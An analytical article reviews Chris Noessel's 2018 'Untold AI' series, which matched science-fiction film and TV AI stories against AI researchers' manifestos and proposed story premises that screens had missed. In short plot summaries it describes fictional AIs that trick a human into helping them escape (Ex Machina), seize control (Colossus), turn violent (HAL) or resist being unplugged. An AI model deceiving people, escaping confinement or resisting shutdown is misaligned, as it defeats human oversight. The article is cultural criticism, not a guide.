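# Untold AI: Chris Noessel's advice to storytellers on the AI stories that film and television leave out

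## 2017 to May 2018: Why Noessel wanted new AI stories and how he looked for them

In April 2018 the interaction designer Chris Noessel began *Untold AI*, a series of blog posts comparing what science-fiction films and television shows suggest about artificial intelligence (AI) with what AI researchers and institutes were urging people to do about it. He wanted to find subjects that the researchers considered important but screenwriters had neglected, and to pass them on to writers.

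Noessel worked at IBM at the time. He and Nathan Shedroff had written *Make It So* (2012), about what designers can learn from science fiction. He runs the blog Sci-fi interfaces, where the series appeared. According to his publisher's biography, Rosenfeld Media's *Chris Noessel*, he has worked in interaction design for more than 30 years, and his latest book is *Designing Assistant Technology* (2026), about building AI assistants that leave their users more capable and less dependent.

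### The argument behind the series

Noessel gave his reasons in the opening post, *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018). He argued that science fiction sets what the public expects of technology, and of AI in particular, though hardly anyone acknowledges it, and that those expectations affect people's attitudes, conversations, behavior at work, and votes. If films and shows kept telling the public the same misleading stories, it would be worth making "a giant call" to their creators to consider telling new ones. In the blurb for a 2020 talk, *Untold AI video*, he said that most people "know" AI through science fiction.

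Noessel offered this as his own reasoning and cited no studies. Every step is a claim about how people behave, and any of them could be wrong. For example, a viewer might leave *The Terminator* afraid of robots and still vote only on taxes. In calling on storytellers, Noessel also assumed, without saying so, that new stories would change expectations formed by decades of old ones.

Noessel wanted people who make entertainment to take their influence on public opinion more seriously, but he did not want to turn entertainment into propaganda. The two are harder to separate than he suggested, because he judged whether the right stories were being told against a list of recommendations, several of which came from groups that campaign on AI.

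In June 2018 Noessel added that a bad cultural narrative might make people complacent, leaving them vulnerable to bad actors, human or artificial. Or it might frighten them so much that they try to stop AI development altogether and lose its benefits. He worried most about legislators, because a misinformed legislator could undercut progress or encourage exactly the wrong thing. He wanted films to be more accurate, not just gloomier or more cheerful, because the two dangers were opposites.

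### The workshop at Juvet

The project started at a retreat in Norway in September 2017. Andy Budd, a founder of the design firm Clearleft, had booked the Juvet hotel for a group of tired friends and colleagues. AI seemed the obvious theme because the AI thriller *Ex Machina* had been filmed there. In *Norwegian A.I. Retreat*, Budd (2017) describes the 20 attendees as interested parties from design, the arts, the humanities and academia, not as AI experts. He expected that people like them would one day have the job of making AI palatable to the public through storytelling and design. Big Medium's *The Juvet Agenda* (2017) recounts that the group left with more questions than answers after three days of discussion. They published the questions as the Juvet Agenda.

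The retreat ran as an unconference, a meeting whose participants propose the sessions. Noessel proposed one called "AI Narratives", and eight people took part, including him. They wrote every AI they could remember from film and television on red sticky notes, then grouped the notes by theme. Meanwhile, Noessel began a set of yellow notes for the AI community's dire warnings. He also tried sorting the stories by the plot types in *Save the Cat!*, Blake Snyder's screenwriting manual, but later decided they were no use for this. The group doubled its allotted time but still ran out before it could compare the red and yellow notes.

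Noessel does not name Warren Ellis, a screenwriter, comics author and novelist, among the eight, although the guest list in Clearleft's *The artificial intelligence retreat team* includes him. His absence is curious because the advice was for storytellers.

### The survey

Back home, Noessel extended the workshop's list with titles from Wikipedia and a few more that had the keyword AI on the film database IMDb. The list he posted on 9 April 2018 had about 115 entries. It lacked *Forbidden Planet* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though he used HAL, the computer in *2001*, as an example in the same post. He kept correcting the list, and later that month he wrote of filling in "embarrassing oversights". The survey grew that month to 120 films and shows, the earliest being *Metropolis* (1927).

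Noessel loosely defined three kinds of AI. Narrow AI, which he called the AI of the day in 2018, learns and makes decisions within one domain, as a robot vacuum cleaner or a self-driving car does. General AI carries knowledge from one domain to another roughly as people do. His examples are HAL and the robot C-3PO from *Star Wars*. Super AI is far more intelligent than any human. Noessel thought storytellers should treat these kinds differently, because narrow AI gets safer as it gets more intelligent while general AI gets more dangerous.

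Noessel deliberately left out the automatic doors of *Star Trek*. They seem to gauge whether a person means to walk through them, which would take some intelligence, but they pose almost no risk, so there is no lesson to draw from them. He also excluded comic cases such as the fembots of the *Austin Powers* films, because nobody can tell which details belong to the story's world and which are part of the joke.

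Noessel assessed each story as a whole rather than each AI in it. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* has a murderous AI and several helpful ones, and a viewer who sees them together may conclude that people should avoid whatever made the bad one bad. Scoring each AI separately would miss that lesson. This approach works better for films than for long-running television, where Noessel admitted to cheating a little. For *Doctor Who* he considered little beyond the Daleks, and for *Star Trek: The Next Generation* little beyond the android Data.

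### From shows to takeaways

Noessel then reduced each story to what it suggests about real AI. According to the May *Untold AI* post on takeaways, he asked of every show, "What does this show imply that we should do, right now, about AI?" He called the answers takeaways because he had decided that "morals" carried too much baggage.

Noessel interpreted stories from the audience's point of view, not the writer's. If no character remarks that a machine is unusual, and no other AI in the story behaves differently, viewers may reasonably take it as typical of AI, even if the writer meant only that one computer to be a tyrant. On that reading, *Demon Seed*, a film about a computer that terrorises a woman in her home, implies that AI will be evil. Noessel thought this message was stupid but recorded it.

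For each show, he checked whether an existing takeaway fitted and added a new one if none did. He took "AI will need help learning" from an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a spaceship's AI has to learn what counts as a reasonable way to keep someone safe. His spreadsheet let him list several takeaways for one show and use the same takeaway for many shows, whereas at Juvet each sticky note could go in only one cluster. He also dropped clusters that had no practical consequence. For example, many screen AIs used to be human, but he could not see what anyone should do about that.

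Noessel ended up with a list of 35 takeaways. The most common was that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the idea that evil people will use AI for evil ends and then by "AI will seek to subjugate us". The least common was that AI will not be able to fool us. Noessel had asked what each show implies people should do, but all 35 takeaways are predictions or general claims rather than instructions. This mattered when he compared them with the researchers' demands.

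### From manifestos to imperatives

For the other side of the comparison he searched the web and books for what he called manifestos, meaning public statements by people who think about AI on a large scale. He settled on nine:

- the 2008–2009 study by the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research
- the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference in California
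- a page on the benefits of AI from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks
- the same institute's open letter on AI, with its list of research priorities, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk
- *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and hostile states might exploit the technology
- the mission statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
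- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies set up
- Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*
- Stuart Armstrong's book *Smarter Than Us*

He left out the Juvet Agenda because he had helped to write it and wanted a more objective result.

Noessel extracted imperatives such as "AI must be free from bias" and "We must fund AI research" from these texts. For each one, he checked the other manifestos for similar imperatives and merged the overlaps. He calls this "lossy compression" in the post on manifestos, *Untold AI*. The published list has 41 imperatives, some of which include more specific demands. "We must create effective public policy", for example, includes liability law and a ban on autonomous weapons. He classed 22 imperatives as general, 11 as short-term and eight as long-term. The long-term ones are mostly relevant once general AI exists.

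### Matching the two lists

Before matching, he set a few items aside. He gave a "pass" to the imperative that people should create only beneficial intelligence, since a story can serve that end by showing the dangers. He also gave a pass to the need for better design tools because design work is not cinegenic, his word for what plays well on screen, though in June he counted design tools among the gaps. He removed takeaways that repeat myths about AI, using a list from the Future of Life Institute to identify them. He also left out the idea of AI as a useful servant, which is a premise of every manifesto, and the idea that copying an AI would multiply its faults.

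Noessel then tagged each remaining takeaway with every imperative it related to. His example is "AI will seek to subjugate us". *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a defence computer seizes control and forces humans to obey, is that kind of story. Noessel linked the takeaway to two imperatives. The first is that AI must be valid, which he explains as making sure that it does not do what people don't want it to do. Colossus fails this because nobody wants a defence computer to rule them. The second is that the goals of a general AI must be aligned with human goals, and a machine that subjugates people to pursue its task does not meet that requirement.

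The link joins a prediction of trouble to a precaution against it. The story does not have to show anyone taking the precaution or explain how engineers might check a system's validity. The wording of an imperative also affects how many stories match it. Validity is so broad that almost any film about a dangerous machine will match, while a narrow demand like liability law will match only stories about more or less exactly that subject. Some of the gaps Noessel found may therefore reflect how specifically a manifesto phrased its demand as much as what screenwriters neglected.

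Noessel drew the links between takeaways and imperatives as a Sankey diagram, a chart that joins items in columns with bands, and set his spreadsheet to highlight any item without a link. He labelled the unlinked takeaways "pure fiction", and the unlinked imperatives were the untold stories of the title.

### How the limits of the method could change the list

Noessel acknowledged that his method was rough, calling the tagging "much more of a craft than a science" and saying of the manifestos that there was "just me and my interpretive skills". Because he worked alone, nobody knows how often a second viewer would have tagged the shows the same way, and disagreements could lengthen or shorten the list of gaps. For example, Noessel judged reliability to be missing because the AIs on screen always seem to work. But HAL in *2001* reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound, and another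 viewer might well have counted that as a takeaway about reliability and taken reliability off the list.

He also expected an English-language bias in the survey and in the databases behind it. American companies had at least a share in 103 of the 120 productions. India makes far more films than the United States but supplied only four entries, and Nigeria supplied none. In *Untold AI*'s April post on countries, Noessel took this to mean that film-makers there were less interested in AI, but his sources could equally have overlooked their work. If anything, this bias makes the list of untold stories too long, because adding missed shows could only shorten it. His shortcut with long television series has the same effect, because any of the hundreds of episodes he did not consider might have dealt with a missing imperative. How much this matters depends on whose expectations are at stake, since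 a Nigerian drama about AI and liability would fill a gap in world cinema but have very little effect on the expectations of a legislator in Washington who never sees it.

Noessel had written in April that blockbusters matter more than obscure titles because more people see them, but when he counted takeaways in May he gave every story the same weight. He conceded that audiences had probably spent much longer with Data's wish to become human than with Ultron's wish to destroy humanity, but said that measuring exposure was beyond a "hobbyist blog". A single link, even through one little-seen film, was enough to count an imperative as told, so his list of gaps would have been considerably longer if he had required a minimum audience.

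Noessel admitted that his data might also under-represent narrow AI, which is hard to notice in the background of a show. He did not think this mattered much, since narrow AI already existed and required no speculation. But several of the short-term imperatives, such as the demand that an AI state how confident it is in its decisions, apply to narrow systems as much as to any other. Those are the imperatives that a survey full of robots and talking computers was most likely to leave unmatched.

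Noessel said less about how he chose the manifestos, though he invited readers to suggest others. Three of the nine came from the Future of Life Institute, which held the Asilomar conference and supplied the list of myths. None came from a government or a trade union. Each new manifesto can add imperatives that the others lack. When Noessel added the Juvet Agenda in July, he needed a new imperative about models of governance and a matching takeaway.

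## June 2018: The missing stories and the plots he proposed

On 12 June 2018 Noessel published a list of the imperatives that matched nothing in his survey. He counted 27, compared with 22 that he had seen on screen. He sorted both sets into five groups, suggested why screenwriters had neglected each group, and offered 19 premises for new stories.

### Build the right AI

The first group is about what an AI should be like. Noessel wanted narrow AI to be ethical, transparent and equitable. He wanted general AI to have goals compatible with human welfare before it could develop into a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. He had seen 11 imperatives of this kind on screen, including freedom from bias and the ability to unplug a machine without it retaliating. Seven were missing:

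- AI must be secure, so that malefactors cannot get at it.
- AI must make clear how confident it is in its decisions.
- AI must have reasons that people can understand, especially in court cases and after failures.
- AI must be accountable to the people it makes decisions about.
- AI should be able to learn as humans do.
- Researchers should build superintelligences that balance each other, so that none has a monopoly.
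- AI must be reliable.

Noessel criticized film and television for seldom giving AIs a reason to be good or bad. The audience learns only that BB-8, a robot in *Star Wars*, is good because someone programmed it that way. Villains are often bad for no reason or for a silly one, such as inborn evil or a human desire for revenge. He gave *I, Robot* as an example, but it is a poor one because the computer in that film does have a reason for seizing power. It takes its instructions to protect people to an extreme.

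He admitted that it is hard to write an interesting story about an AI that simply works well. He suggested leaving such an AI in the background and letting it have interesting effects on the story's world.

He offered three plots for this group. In one, Sherlock Holmes is an AI and Watson is its much slower human minder, who finds out that Holmes created an AI Moriarty to keep itself in work. In another, a hacker falls through a hole in a superintelligence's server into a psychedelic wonderland whose characters are based on principles of AI. The third is about a jurist and an AI judge.

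### How accountability became a plot

In the May post on manifestos, *Untold AI* defines accountability as "human recourse and provenance". Recourse means being able to appeal to a person, and provenance presumably means a record of where a decision came from. By June, Noessel had dropped provenance and defined accountability as the right of anyone subject to an AI's decision to object and request human review.

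Two of his manifestos come close to calling for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for any autonomous system involved in judicial decisions to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. That would let an official check the system, but it gives the defendant no right of appeal. The tenets of the Partnership on AI call for AI research and development to be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders, which is a demand on developers.

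European law is closer to Noessel's wording. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. An AI judge would more likely need a specific law to authorise it, in which case the regulation requires suitable safeguards but does not explicitly require human review.

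None of the 35 takeaways is about appealing a machine's ruling. Noessel observed that screen science fiction does not show a human court clearing the accused after an AI's ruling. A reader commenting on the April *Untold AI* survey named an episode of the BBC series *Blake's 7* in which a computer presides over a court martial. The reader did not mention an appeal, and the series was not on Noessel's list.

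Noessel's plot is set in "Human Recourse", apparently an office whose name puns on human resources. A jurist there inherits cases from an AI judge. She discovers that someone has replaced the judge because a secret trial convicted the original of a mind crime against her. A mind crime is making a sentient simulated mind suffer, so the twist suggests that the jurist, or a copy of her, is a simulation.

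This could make a good thriller, but the right to human review is only its setting. The twist depends on mind crimes, which Noessel had listed among the imperatives already seen. The court convicts the AI of a crime rather than overturning one of the AI's rulings. To fill the gap, a writer would have to add a defendant who objects to a ruling and a person who reviews the case. AI judges have since appeared on screen in *Artificial Justice* (2024) and *Mercy* (2026).

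### Build the AI right

The second group covers the process of making AI and the people involved. Noessel had seen only two of its imperatives on screen. One was to borrow practices from older fields whose technology can also do harm, and the other was to study how people respond psychologically to AI. Seven were missing: funding for research, design tools, cooperation among researchers, encouragement of innovation, a broad dialogue about machine ethics, a wider range of stakeholders and experts, and "golden-mean world-model precision". He did not explain the last, which presumably means giving an AI a picture of the world that is neither too crude nor too detailed.

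His explanation was that building things does not film well. The work is slow and repetitive, with many false starts, and the product often looks wrong until just before the end. Films therefore reduce it to a montage, if they show it at all. The closest thing he found to an exception was the television series *Person of Interest*, which shows the making of its AI only in flashbacks relevant to the present-day action.

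Noessel suggested two remedies. Writers could show bad practice and the bad AI it produces, or they could use long-form television, with a frame story to connect the development work.

None of his four plots clearly takes up the first remedy. In one, an underdog team of students builds an AI for a competition in an unexpected way and beats its arrogant rivals. In another, a boy becomes responsible for an infant AI when he has his bar mitzvah. He has to teach it to be a good companion, and he grows up himself in the process. In a third, an aspiring artist who works in quality assurance at a testing laboratory steals an AI's identity for a chance at national fame. The fourth retells the myth of Pygmalion, who fell in love with a statue he had made, but uses something other than sculpture. Noessel conceded that this was close to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his operating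 system.

The student competition best answers Noessel's own objection because it gives the development work a deadline, an opponent and a visible result, as a sports film does with training. The bar mitzvah story also fits the first group's missing imperative about human-like learning. But nobody in the four plots has to find money for research or argue over who should be consulted.

### Manage the risks

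Film and television had already covered several of the risks in the third group, including autonomous weapons, loss of privacy and the concentration of intelligence in one group's hands. They had not covered methods for evaluating risk, or the need to manage labour markets that AI upends, to share the benefits fairly, or to create effective public policy on liability, humanitarian law and criminal justice.

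Noessel reasoned that every bad AI on screen is a failure of risk management, but films usually leave out how it became bad. Real risk managers try to find dangers in advance, and when they succeed, nothing happens. He supposed this made for dull stories, so writers prefer to start after something has gone wrong.

His four plots are on a grander scale than the missing imperatives:

- Five colony ships with differently evolved AIs set out for a distant star. Four are lost because their crews fail to manage one of the risks, and the slowest and most cautious survives to meet an alien AI.
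- A woman in a future utopia recreates the 21st century virtually. Its capitalism infects the AIs around her, and by the end it has infected her too.
- Anarchists smash government servers without knowing that these contain superintelligences, which escape and fight each other while people hide underground.
- The film *Forbidden Planet*, without its monsters, gains an ancient automated museum of fallen civilisations. Each one's AI was its "Great Filter", a barrier that stops civilisations from lasting, and the final exhibit is still in progress.

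The colony ships fit their group best, because comparing four failures with one survivor makes the audience work out which precautions mattered, which is a rough way of evaluating risk. The utopia story touches on who benefits from AI, though it is closer to the imperative to rein in "ultracapitalist" AI, which Noessel had listed as seen.

### Monitor the AIs

Noessel argued that any true AI is somewhat unpredictable, and that dishonest providers can build their own interests into it. People therefore need ways to measure what AIs can do and monitors that warn them in time to act. Of the two imperatives in this group, he listed the call for new metrics to show when AI is heading in a dangerous direction as missing from film and television, and the call to watch for malicious AI as already present.

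Even so, he wrote about monitoring as if it were missing altogether, and when he asked himself why, he answered, "I have no idea." He ruled out *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people before they commit crimes, because its predictions come from clairvoyant humans, not software. Police and courtroom dramas have proven formulas, so he thought adding AIs to them should be easy.

Two of his plots borrow those formulas. In one, a private detective who distrusts technology investigates misbehaving AIs, then gets his most lucrative job from a general AI. The other is a courtroom drama about the impeachment of a president who has been dismantling democracy because a foreign power coerced him, "only this time it's AI". Noessel did not say whether the AI is the president or the power behind him.

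The other plots are stranger. In one, a man who suffers like the biblical Job learns that he is part of the immune system of a super AI spanning the galaxy. In another, what looks like an Amish coming-of-age ritual turns out to belong to a culture whose job is to police AIs. All the plots except the impeachment story involve someone or something that guards against trouble, but none has a character who needs to work out what to measure.

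### Encourage an accurate cultural narrative

None of the fifth group's imperatives had appeared on screen. They were to avoid overhyping AI, increase the public's understanding of it, increase legislators' understanding in particular, and partner researchers with legislators. Avoiding hype is meant to prevent another "AI winter", a period when disappointment reduces interest and funding. The April *Untold AI* survey dates two of these, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. It also records that the number of AI films and shows did not closely follow these winters, which suggests that audiences can stay interested in AI when its funders do not.

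Noessel explained these imperatives differently. He thought they concern how writers tell stories, whatever the subject. A film about a bank robbery could meet them if it portrayed the bank's AI accurately. If so, his method could never have found them, because he looked for what a plot implies about AI and didn't score its accuracy.

But he was only partly right to treat the group this way, since a writer could easily make a drama about a researcher who advises a senator. He offered four plots for the group:

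- A politician whips up fear of AI as others once did of communism. He kills public funding, and secret corporate and military AI flourishes until it takes over.
- A shot-for-shot remake of *The Monsters Are Due on Maple Street*, the *Twilight Zone* episode in which aliens turn neighbours against each other, reveals a different culprit.
- An addictive show about stupid robot blunders makes AI risk seem laughable while an AI begins to take control. A reporter dies mysteriously while trying to interview the show's creator.
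- In a cooperative board game, players try to control an AI as it develops six superpowers, and aggressive players doom everyone.

The politician and the robot show both spread misleading stories about AI, which puts Noessel's two worries, panic and complacency, into a plot. He knew the board game did not belong on a list for the screen, but he loved the idea and would have pursued it if he had had the time or expertise.

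### Why screens miss the details

Looking across the groups, Noessel concluded that science fiction tells many stories about the right AI and about managing risks, but usually leaves out the important details. He blamed poor knowledge of AI among audiences and producers.

Audiences understand AI only vaguely, so they may find a bad premise as plausible as a good one. In *Electric Dreams*, a computer becomes sentient after someone spills champagne on it. Noessel thought many viewers might find this no sillier than a general AI that tricks people into helping it escape. Better-informed viewers would balk at *Electric Dreams* and take *Her* as a serious warning. But viewers learn about AI partly from the themes that films repeat, and producers approve scripts based on what they think those viewers will accept, so they may make a film even when they know the script is nonsense.

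Noessel called this a chicken-and-egg problem and thought the main way to persuade producers was to have audiences who knew more about AI. This weakens his appeal to writers, because a producer can still reject a script that follows his advice, and audiences are supposed to learn about AI partly from films like the rejected one. Their other source of knowledge in his account, direct experience of AI, does not depend on Hollywood.

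Near the end of the post, Noessel also suggested that monitoring stories are lacking because a writer has to explain the AI and then the monitor, which slows the story down. He expected such stories only once AI on screen had settled into conventions that audiences recognised. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that adding AIs to police and courtroom dramas should be easy, although a familiar formula would leave a writer less to explain.

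### Recounting the list

The number of imperatives printed in the June post does not match Noessel's total. The table counts every imperative he listed, including the specific ones, but leaves out the general heading "effective public policy", which he put in both columns.

| Group | Seen | Missing | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the right AI | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Build the AI right | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Manage the risks | 8 | 6 | 4 |
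| Monitor the AIs | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Encourage an accurate cultural narrative | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 25 | 19 |

The seen column has 22 entries, which matches Noessel's figure, but the missing column has 25 rather than 27. Counting the policy heading as missing would raise that only to 26. His July poster, made after he had added more manifestos, gives 29.

Some items also seem to be in the wrong column. Noessel listed superintelligences that balance each other as missing, but "Multiple AIs balance" is one of the 35 takeaways in the May *Untold AI* post. He may have been distinguishing AIs that happen to balance each other from AIs that people deliberately build to do so. If so, he was stricter here than he was with "AI will seek to subjugate us", which he matched to imperatives that no character has to carry out.

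It is also doubtful that stories about AI security were missing. Later that month Noessel praised *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, which was in his survey, for its portrayal of a hacked crime-control system, an example of what happens when malefactors can gain access to an AI.

Noessel contradicted himself about inductive goals and models, which would let an AI infer causes from a few related facts. He listed them as seen on screen, but a few lines later gave them as an example of what is missing. His later praise of *Person of Interest* for its "strong induction" supports the first classification. If inductive goals stay classified as seen, and security and the balancing superintelligences are added to them, the number of missing imperatives falls to 23.

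### Gaps without plots

Noessel spread his plots almost evenly across the groups, regardless of how much was missing from each. Monitoring had one missing imperative and got four plots, while labour markets, liability law and stated confidence levels got none of their own. But he recommended plot generators that writers could combine with any imperative, so he probably didn't mean to cover every gap himself.

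Still, one of his manifestos, the open letter on AI, offered better material for these subjects than some of the premises he wrote. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the letter's research priorities in full in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. On liability, they imagine self-driving cars halving the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, and the carmakers receiving 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. A courtroom drama about one of those lawsuits would need no superintelligence and very little exposition.

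Russell and colleagues point out that unemployment is not the same as leisure and has deep links to unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation. They ask what has helped people flourish when they did not need to work, from the aristocrats of antiquity to many citizens of Qatar today. A family drama in which an AI takes one parent's job could explore that question.

Noessel's example for confidence levels could be the start of a comedy. In it, an AI recommends going back to school for a doctorate when it is only 16% certain.

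Seven of Noessel's 19 premises involve superintelligence and AI takeovers: the hacker in the server, the anarchists, the museum, the Job story, the fearmongering politician, the robot-blunder show and the board game. Film and television already had plenty of such stories, since "AI will seek to subjugate us" was the third most common takeaway in his survey.

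## Which stories to drop, which shows to copy, and the poster of July 2018

Shortly before he published the missing stories, Noessel listed the stories he wanted writers to drop. These were the pure-fiction takeaways, which matched no imperative in his manifestos. He argued that if people want audiences to think rationally about AI, "we should stop telling these kinds of stories", or at least teach audiences to recognise them as invention.

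### The pure-fiction list

He suggested four reasons why researchers might not be interested in these takeaways:

- General AI is still a long way off. This is his reason for dropping stories in which AIs are ordinary citizens, like the robot Twiki in *Buck Rogers in the 25th Century*, or a separate class of citizen, like the androids of *Westworld*.
- AI will mostly be what people program it to be. He therefore rejected stories in which AI is evil from the start, develops feelings by accident, wants to become human, is too human, or learns to value life. He added stories in which copying a human mind into a machine has unintended effects, because few computer scientists expect to reach general AI that way.
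- Some stories are really about people. In these, AI will never be able to fool us, or humans gladly copy themselves into machines to escape disease and death.
- Some things go without saying. His example is that an AI able to copy itself will multiply its faults.

Noessel announced 12 takeaways but described only 11. The twelfth may be the idea that AI will be a useful servant, which he had set aside along with the self-copying AI before matching the two lists.

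Accidental sentience annoyed Noessel partly because it was so common. It was the tenth most frequent takeaway in the survey. He accepted that engineers might one day program an AI to evolve towards something like emotions, but not that spilled champagne could do it. He was more forgiving in *Evaluating strong AI interfaces in sci-fi*, another post on his blog, where he wrote that the creation of AI "often has to get a pass" because computer scientists do not know how to build general AI either. Writers still have a good reason to avoid accidents, because the audience can't learn which design decisions to avoid if none of them made the machine dangerous.

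Noessel described evil AI as an old villain in a new costume, especially common between 1965 and 1985. One of his examples is the computer that rules the digital world of *Tron*. He thought writers had mostly given up this story, apart from the *Terminator* series. In his *Untold AI* post on trends, he offers a practical explanation for its appeal, which is that writers who make the villain a machine don't have to call any particular group of people evil. Noessel wanted villains to have a reason for what they do, because people can only prevent a danger if they know where it comes from.

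Noessel considered the story of a machine that learns to love us the worst of all, though also the most comforting. His example was *Chappie*, about a police robot that a criminal gang raises. In such stories it does not matter how an AI starts out, because humans are so lovable that it will eventually learn to love them. A viewer who believed this would see little need to give an AI the right goals from the start.

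Noessel's reason about general AI is less convincing, because the manifestos also cover problems that would arise only with very advanced AI. He counted one of these, mind crimes, among the imperatives. If we should already worry that a simulated mind might suffer, it is hard to see why the question of its legal status should wait. He admitted that personhood raises good questions, and that science fiction can use the far future to talk about the present.

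The list also mixes ideas that Noessel thought false with ideas he thought true but unimportant. He considered it "kind of true" that an AI could copy itself, for example. He classed a takeaway as pure fiction if none of the nine manifestos mentioned anything related to it, which is not evidence that it is wrong. He called his reasons "educated guesses" and asked the people who wrote the manifestos to correct him.

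Noessel added three myths from the Future of Life Institute's list that no manifesto had addressed: that robots are the main concern, that AI cannot control humans, and that machines cannot have goals. About 74% of the AIs in his survey were robots, so films could easily give viewers the idea that robots are the main concern even if no character said so. He countered the myth about goals by pointing out that even a thermostat has one.

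### What the reviews can tell a writer

Noessel also gave writers, directors and producers a commercial reason to avoid certain premises. In *Untold AI*, he ranked 34 takeaways by the average Tomatometer score of the shows that shared each one. The score is the percentage of critics' reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes that are positive. He warned that the odds were against anyone working with a premise near the bottom of the ranking.

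The three lowest, all on his pure-fiction list, were self-copying AI (21%), AI that learns to value life (40%) and accidental sentience (42%).

Noessel printed the scores behind the figure for accidental sentience. Twelve shows had the takeaway, and he left out two that had no rating. The other ten average 43%, not 42%, but the bigger problem is how much they differ. *Stealth*, about an AI fighter plane, scored 13%, while *Avengers: Age of Ultron* scored 75%. Critics were reviewing whole films, including the acting and the script, so a low average does not show that the premise put them off. The Tomatometer also leaves out ticket sales, which a producer would want to know before deciding that a premise was bad for business.

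Some of the averages depend on very few shows. For example, only two comedies had the takeaway that AI will be too human. Noessel had noticed the same problem when he ranked countries by their ratings. Hungary came top and Bulgaria bottom, each with a single film, and he expected more films would have moved both towards the middle. He also cautioned in that post that a high rating is "not a measure of whether you're telling the stories we ought to be".

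*Black Mirror* distorts the ranking too. Noessel had only one rating for the whole anthology series, so he gave every episode the same high score. This probably helped the takeaway about mind crimes, which the series often features, reach 95%.

The ranking also contradicts his other advice. The top takeaway, with 96%, is "AI will not be able to fool us", which was the rarest in the survey and one he wanted writers to drop. He thought it narcissistic, and harmful at a time when people need to be more sceptical of what they see. Two ideas he later praised in his award winners are near the bottom: that an AI's fixed goals will be a problem (53%) and that it will interpret instructions in surprising ways (52%).

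Overall, though, the 11 pure-fiction takeaways have an average rating of about 58%, compared with 71% for the other 23. That is a little encouraging for a writer who wants to follow his advice, but the averages have the same weaknesses as the individual figures. Noessel had done the exercise "on a lark" and wrote that he "did not claim this was a clean science".

In another post he looked for combinations of takeaways that writers had not yet tried. He calculated a correlation for every pair and reported that only one pair had never appeared in the same show: "Who controls the drones has the power" and "AI will seek to subjugate us". That can't be right, because the two comedies about AI that is too human would then have to contain nearly all the other takeaways between them. Writers therefore have many more unused combinations than he thought, although he warned that a new combination is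 not necessarily a story worth telling.

### The Fritzes

After publishing the missing stories, Noessel named the ten shows he thought stuck most closely to the science. He presented them as winners at the Fritzes, an imaginary awards ceremony named after Fritz Lang, the director of *Metropolis*. The presenters are AIs from film and television. One of them, a spaceship, objects to honouring *Alien* because a survivor blows up the ship with its AI on board.

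A show got one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for each "pointless and distracting myth". Noessel then multiplied the sum by the show's Tomatometer score, because he wanted to reward shows that told the right stories well:

score = (matching takeaways − 5 × myths) × Tomatometer score

Suppose a courtroom drama has five matching takeaways, no myths and a Tomatometer score of 80%. Its score is 5 × 0.8 = 4. A robot comedy has three matching takeaways and one myth, which subtracts 5, for a sum of 3 − 5 = −2. If 90% of its reviews are positive, it scores −1.8. If only 20% are positive, it scores −0.4, which is better, because good reviews lower the ranking of any show with a negative sum.

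Noessel could have avoided this by multiplying only the matching takeaways by the Tomatometer score and subtracting the penalty afterwards. The comedy would then get −2.3 with good reviews and −4.4 with bad ones. The flaw probably made no difference to the top ten, since shows with a negative sum are unlikely to have come close to it.

| Place | Show | What Noessel praised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) | Many dangers of superintelligence, and no myths |
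| 2 | *Alien* (1979) | A company uses a computer and an android for evil purposes |
| 3 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | An AI sticks to its goals, and two AIs balance each other for a while |
| 4 | *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | A useful AI becomes violent when its goals leave people out |
| 5 | *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* (2015) | Whoever controls the algorithms controls everything |
| 6 | *Ex Machina* (2014) | A confined AI tricks a person into helping it escape |
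| 7 | "Autofac", an episode of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* | A corporate AI pursues sales at any cost to people |
| 8 | *The Terminator* (1984) | People would be safer if they could switch the machines off |
| 9 | *Metropolis* (1927) | The rich use a robot against the poor |
| 10 | *Prometheus* (2012) | An android becomes dangerous when people no longer matter to its goals |

*Person of Interest* won by a wide margin, according to Noessel, though he did not publish the scores. In the series, a small team uses a back door into a government anti-terrorism AI, the Machine, to save people from crimes. The Machine's makers have tightly constrained it, and the team later has to fight a rival superintelligence that has no constraints. Noessel praised the series for showing how an AI might follow an instruction literally with results nobody wanted, and how it might control people through money.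 He was also impressed that the series ran for five years without falling back on the usual myths.

The series' long run gave it many chances to make mistakes, as Noessel pointed out, but also many chances to collect points. Under his formula, a film that thoroughly explores only one idea cannot score more than one point, however good it is. This may be why *Her* is not among the ten, although he had just written that better-informed viewers would take it as an important warning.

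*The Terminator* is an odd winner, since Noessel had named its series as the one still telling stories about evil AI. He did not make clear whether the penalty for myths applied to such stories. If it did, the film would have needed at least six matching takeaways to score above zero, but his presenters mention only two concerns: being able to shut the machines off and making human welfare part of their goals.

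The awards are also a poor guide to the untold stories. No winner could earn a point for a missing imperative, because no show in the survey matched one. Noessel honoured six of the ten partly for showing an AI that disregards human welfare, which audiences had already seen many times. *Person of Interest* is the most useful model because it at least shows some of the work of building an AI, as he had noted in June.

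### The poster

By July the series had grown to 11 posts and about 17,000 words. On 10 July 2018 Noessel put the whole analysis on a poster, with his original question about untold stories at the top.

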